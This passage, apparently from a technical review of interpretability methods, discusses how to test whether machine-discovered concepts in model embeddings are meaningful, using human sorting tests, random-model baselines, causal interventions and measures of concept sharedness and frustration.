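BERT tends to place similar sentences close together, so the few sentences at the far end of any direction probably have something in common. The annotators may have described those sentences correctly, but their descriptions are no evidence that the direction has a meaning across the whole dataset.

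*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with automatic scores. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random parameters. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the marked words in a text activate the feature.

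In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores, especially the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random embedding for each occurrence of a word. The scores then fell to about the level of guessing.

The descriptions of the random models' features may have been accurate. Many of these features seemed to respond to one or a few words, and a random network can give the same word a recognisable pattern each time. "Responds to the word *river*" could be an accurate description even though the pattern comes from the text and the model has learned nothing. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random models and measuring how abstract the features are.

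*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems coherent to its audience, and faithful if it describes what the model is actually doing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many plausible stories can fit any behaviour after the fact, so written explanations are especially prone to false positives.

People can find an explanation plausible even when it is wrong about the model. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 features. An automatic score gave the same pass or fail verdict as one annotator on 38 features and as the other on 37. This agreement is good, but it doesn't show that the explanations are correct about the model.

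### A human evaluation of 33,732 machine-named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a much larger collection of named concepts to train a language model whose predictions pass through them. They first had a language model tag passages of text with topics, then embedded the nearly 14 million different tags and grouped them into 80,000 clusters with k-means. A language model rated how coherent each cluster was, and they discarded about 17,000. They had it name the rest and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts.

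Madsen and colleagues recognised that tags can end up together because they share words and not a meaning, and that a language model may still give such a cluster a confident name. To test for this, they ran a study in two phases. For each concept, they made a list of the words w that were unusually common in passages with the concept c:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word that appears in 2% of the concept's passages but only 0.02% of all passages has a lift of 100.

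In phase one, nine annotators saw the word lists for 100 concepts without the machine's names. They wrote their own name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2. The annotators who rated a concept all agreed on whether it was coherent in only 53% of cases.

In phase two, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

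| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator, from phase one | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |
| A deliberately generic name (8 ratings only) | 1.62 |

The annotators gave the wrong names low ratings, so they did not simply approve anything fluent. The machine's names also outscored the human names by more for concepts with clearer word lists (about 0.5 points) than for those with unclear ones (0.22). This would be surprising if the language model were inventing names regardless of the evidence.

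The comparison with human names was uneven, however, because the language model wrote its names from a sample of 50 to 100 tags in each cluster, whereas the annotators had only the word lists. The study also covered a very small part of the collection. Phase two tested one concept in a thousand. Phase one took ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest, so science supplied about a tenth of the sample although it makes up 38% of the collection. Madsen and colleagues say that their results validate their method of naming concepts, not each individual concept. The annotators also judged lists of words, so we don't know how well they could use the names to sort new passages.

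### Sorting twenty new items

A sorting test directly measures whether people can apply a candidate concept. For example, we could show a volunteer examples from both sides of the grouping without naming the concept, then ask them to sort twenty new items. We would toss a coin to choose which side each new item comes from.

If the candidate means nothing to the volunteer, each answer has a 50% chance of being right. Twenty answers can be right or wrong in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and in 4,845 of these exactly 16 are right. Adding the ways to get 17, 18, 19 and 20 right gives the probability of at least 16 correct answers:

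(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.006

With this pass mark, we would expect about 0.6 of 100 meaningless candidates to pass, with a 45% chance that at least one does. If we tested 33,732 meaningless candidates, about 200 would pass.

The same calculation gives the chance of passing for volunteers who partly recognise the concept.

| Volunteer's accuracy in the long run | Chance of at least 16 right out of 20 |
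|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 75% | 41% |
| 90% | 96% |

How far we can trust a pass depends on what share of the candidates is meaningful. Suppose one in a hundred is meaningful, and volunteers sort those with 90% accuracy. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 96 meaningful ones and 58 meaningless ones would pass, so more than a third of the passes would be false. A pass mark of 18 would let through only about two meaningless candidates, but it would also reject almost a third of the meaningful ones.

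A volunteer can also pass by using the wrong rule, such as sorting by animal when the candidate concept is the background. If the two rules gave the same answer for five pictures out of six, such a volunteer would pass 77% of the time. The new pictures should therefore include many for which the two rules give different answers.

### Studies in which people apply or pick out concepts

Laina and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, with 25,829 participants. Participants saw ten photographs from a cluster and chose which of two new ones belonged with them. In another version, a short written description replaced the ten photographs. The wrong photograph usually came from a random cluster, but in a harder version it came from the most similar cluster.

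The researchers sorted the clusters by purity, which measures how closely a cluster matches a single ImageNet class:

purity = 1 − H / log 1,000

Here H is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the cluster. Purity is 1 for a cluster from a single class and about 0.5 for one spread evenly over 32 classes. The table gives the share of correct choices for clusters of MoCo embeddings, where guessing would give 50%.

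| Purity | Examples, random wrong photograph | Examples, similar wrong photograph | Written description, random wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 96.5% | 62.5% | 96.5% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100.0% | 63.5% | 98.0% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% |

People learned clusters with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6 almost as well as real ImageNet classes, for which accuracy was 99.0%. These clusters would score badly on a benchmark, but people could see what the photographs in each one had in common. When the wrong photographs came from similar clusters, though, people did little better than guessing. They often couldn't see what separated one cluster from the next, probably because the methods had split natural groups into several pieces. Whether a cluster passes therefore depends largely on the choice of wrong photographs, and a sorting test that takes them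 from random clusters will make most candidates look good.

Descriptions sometimes worked better than examples. For the least pure SeLa clusters, participants were right 84.2% of the time with a description and 71.8% with examples, because a phrase such as "low quality photo" can be clearer than ten blurry pictures.

Another kind of test doesn't require naming the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) had people find the one example that did not activate a feature among others that did. When the others were the examples that activated the feature most strongly, people were right 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They did worse with weaker examples but still beat guessing. A language model's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, which suggests that it could replace people for routine checks. The human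 scores were mostly higher, so the model would probably reject some features that people understand.

In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read machine-written descriptions of features and predicted whether each feature would be active on a passage of text. Their combined predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result only estimates accuracy for top-scoring features. Getting 27 of 30 right by guessing is extremely unlikely, so some of the descriptions must be informative. But each feature was tested on only one passage, which can't show whether that feature's description is right.

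In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), De Santis, Bich and colleagues asked 72 participants 18 questions each. Participants chose the picture that best represented a concept, found the intruder in a set of pictures that otherwise shared a concept, and named the concept that a set of pictures illustrated. The researchers report that participants found the concepts from their method more intuitive than those from earlier methods.

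### Whether the model uses the concept

A concept that everyone recognises may play no part in the model's decisions. Madsen and colleagues note that a linear probe can show that embeddings contain information but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept inside the model and measure the effect on its output, as Kondapaneni and colleagues did when they replaced one model's concept scores with scores predicted from another.

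De Santis and colleagues randomly switched their model's concepts on or off and recorded how its accuracy changed. If accuracy stays the same, the model is not relying on the concepts. Any drop in accuracy is an average over many concepts, so testing whether a particular concept matters requires switching only that one.

Madsen and colleagues designed their language model to avoid the problem. The model scores each possible next word by adding contributions from the named concepts, a larger set of unnamed ones, and a remainder, so anyone can see exactly how much a named concept contributed. But the explanation would still be false if the concept had the wrong name, for example if the direction named "academic publishing" actually represented place names.

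### Concepts on which people differ

People often do not share a concept, although the tests so far assume they do. For example, trained annotators frequently disagree about which messages count as hate speech, so volunteers have no single correct sorting to reproduce.

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) examined how two language models represent such a concept. They embedded 100 sentences from each of two classes and divided the average distance between classes by the average distance within them. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

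| Classes | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| Hate speech and other speech | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Ponde and colleagues connect the low ratio for hate speech to the ambiguity of the concept, but the comparison does not isolate ambiguity. The hateful and other messages were all tweets about the 2020 US presidential election, while the academic pairs differed in topic and vocabulary. Even a clear distinction within the same tweets, such as whether they contain a question, might have a ratio near 1. Distances can also miss a distinction that a linear classifier would find, as with makes of car in DINOv2. Still, a method based on clustering would be unlikely to propose hate speech as a candidate concept from these embeddings.

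People also differ over words that seem uncontroversial. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, cites evidence that the meanings people attach to the same word vary markedly and that people are largely unaware of this. Durstewitz proposes a measure of how widely people share a concept. Participants write short responses to a word, such as the first words it brings to mind. A model embeds each participant's responses, and the distance between participants i and j is

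δ = (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) / 2

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the embeddings of their responses. The sharedness of the concept is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of participants. If a discovered concept's name has low sharedness, two people may accept the name and then apply it differently. The measure depends on the embedding model, so it will miss differences in meaning that the model does not represent.

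An average can hide the fact that some people recognise a concept, so it is better to report each person's results as well. Suppose five volunteers each sort 19 of 20 items correctly, while another five guess and each get 10. The average is 14.5, below the pass mark of 16, although half the volunteers recognised the concept almost perfectly. Those five might be birdwatchers, or speak a language that has a word for the concept.

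### Concepts that conflict with familiar ones

A discovered concept can also contradict what people believe about the concepts they already have. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with people who believe the Earth is flat and navigate using two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. They expect one to grow as the other shrinks, but a traveller who goes down into the ocean gets closer to both. Without the missing concept, depth, the two distances seem to behave inconsistently.

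The definition involves two known concepts and a third direction, which a sparse autoencoder finds in the embeddings. Let Z be the similarity between the two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be the similarities between each of them and the new direction. All three lie between −1 and 1. The three concepts are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

In the example, suppose Z is −0.3 because the two distances are opposed, and S₁ and S₂ are both −0.5 because greater depth reduces both distances. The product S₁ × S₂ is 0.25, which has the opposite sign from Z. The amount of frustration is the size of this product. If several directions conflict with the same pair of concepts, the researchers use the largest value.

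Parisini and colleagues calculate the similarities in a geometry that gives more weight to directions that affect a classifier's predictions. In 50 simulations, this measure was significantly higher when depth worked as it does on a round Earth than when it had no effect on the two distances. Ordinary cosine similarity did not distinguish the two cases.

They also tested concept bottleneck models, which first predict a few named concepts and then use only those to predict the outcome. On 600 artificial datasets, these models were less accurate when an unnamed concept conflicted with the named ones than when it reinforced them. A model without the restriction was about equally accurate in both cases, so the drop came from the missing concept rather than from a harder task.

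Two tests used real data. One involved detecting sarcasm in news headlines, where positive and negative sentiment are opposed but sentiment intensity goes with both. The other involved telling gulls from terns in photographs, using white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. In both tests, frustration between the first two concepts fell when the researchers added the third to the model's named concepts.

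The evidence from these tests is weak. Each had a p-value of 0.0488, based on ten overlapping training sets. The researchers also chose third concepts they already knew to be in conflict, so the tests don't show that the method can discover an unknown concept. Taking the largest value over a dictionary of directions will tend to find some frustration by chance. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect the direction responsible, and a sorting test could then show whether people can learn it.

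### Letting experts choose

*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) suggests offering an expert several sets of concepts instead of one. The method generates many sets that predict the outcome well, then picks a varied selection. It starts with one set and repeatedly adds the set that differs most from its closest match among those already chosen. If the expert finds one concept useful, the method can propose others that complete it.

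One test used an artificial dataset that seven different sets of concepts could explain. The method's twenty proposals included six of the seven sets, while proposals picked with k-means included only one. On hospital measurements, the method recovered four of five concepts that the researchers had defined with clinical thresholds, such as a fast heart rate, but missed the one for blood pressure.

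No experts took part, so these results show that the useful concepts were on the list, but not that an expert would choose them. Testing many proposals also makes it more likely that a meaningless one passes by luck. With 20 meaningless proposals, there is an 11% chance that at least one passes the twenty-item test. Testing the chosen concept again on new items would catch most of these lucky passes. Experts asked for the most sensible proposal will also probably prefer the one closest to what they already believe, and retesting would not remove that bias.

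### Real concepts that people do not recognise

This bias is part of a dilemma in all the human tests. People who believe in a flat Earth would fail depth on a strict test of familiarity. They have no label for it and would be unlikely to think of the name, and an expert among them might choose a proposal that fits the two distances better. We will never find a new concept if we accept only those people already know, but if we accept unfamiliar concepts because they might be new, we have no way to reject meaningless ones.

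A sorting test with examples partly solves this problem, because it tests whether people can learn the concept without requiring them to know it beforehand. Laina and colleagues' participants learned clusters that had no ImageNet label. But people find some real categories hard to apply, such as the gender of a blog's author. At the 60% accuracy they reached on that task, only about 5% of volunteers would pass a test that required at least 16 correct answers out of 20. Lowering the pass mark to 13 would let through 42% of them, but also 13% of people who were guessing.

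Showing more items is a better solution. With 200 posts and a pass mark of 118, about 64% of such volunteers would pass, while fewer than 1% of those who guess would. This takes ten times as much work per candidate, so it makes sense only for the few candidates that other evidence supports, such as a strong effect on the model's output.

If people can't recognise a concept at all, showing them more items will not help, and we would need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the items. For the blog posts, this could be a record of who wrote them.
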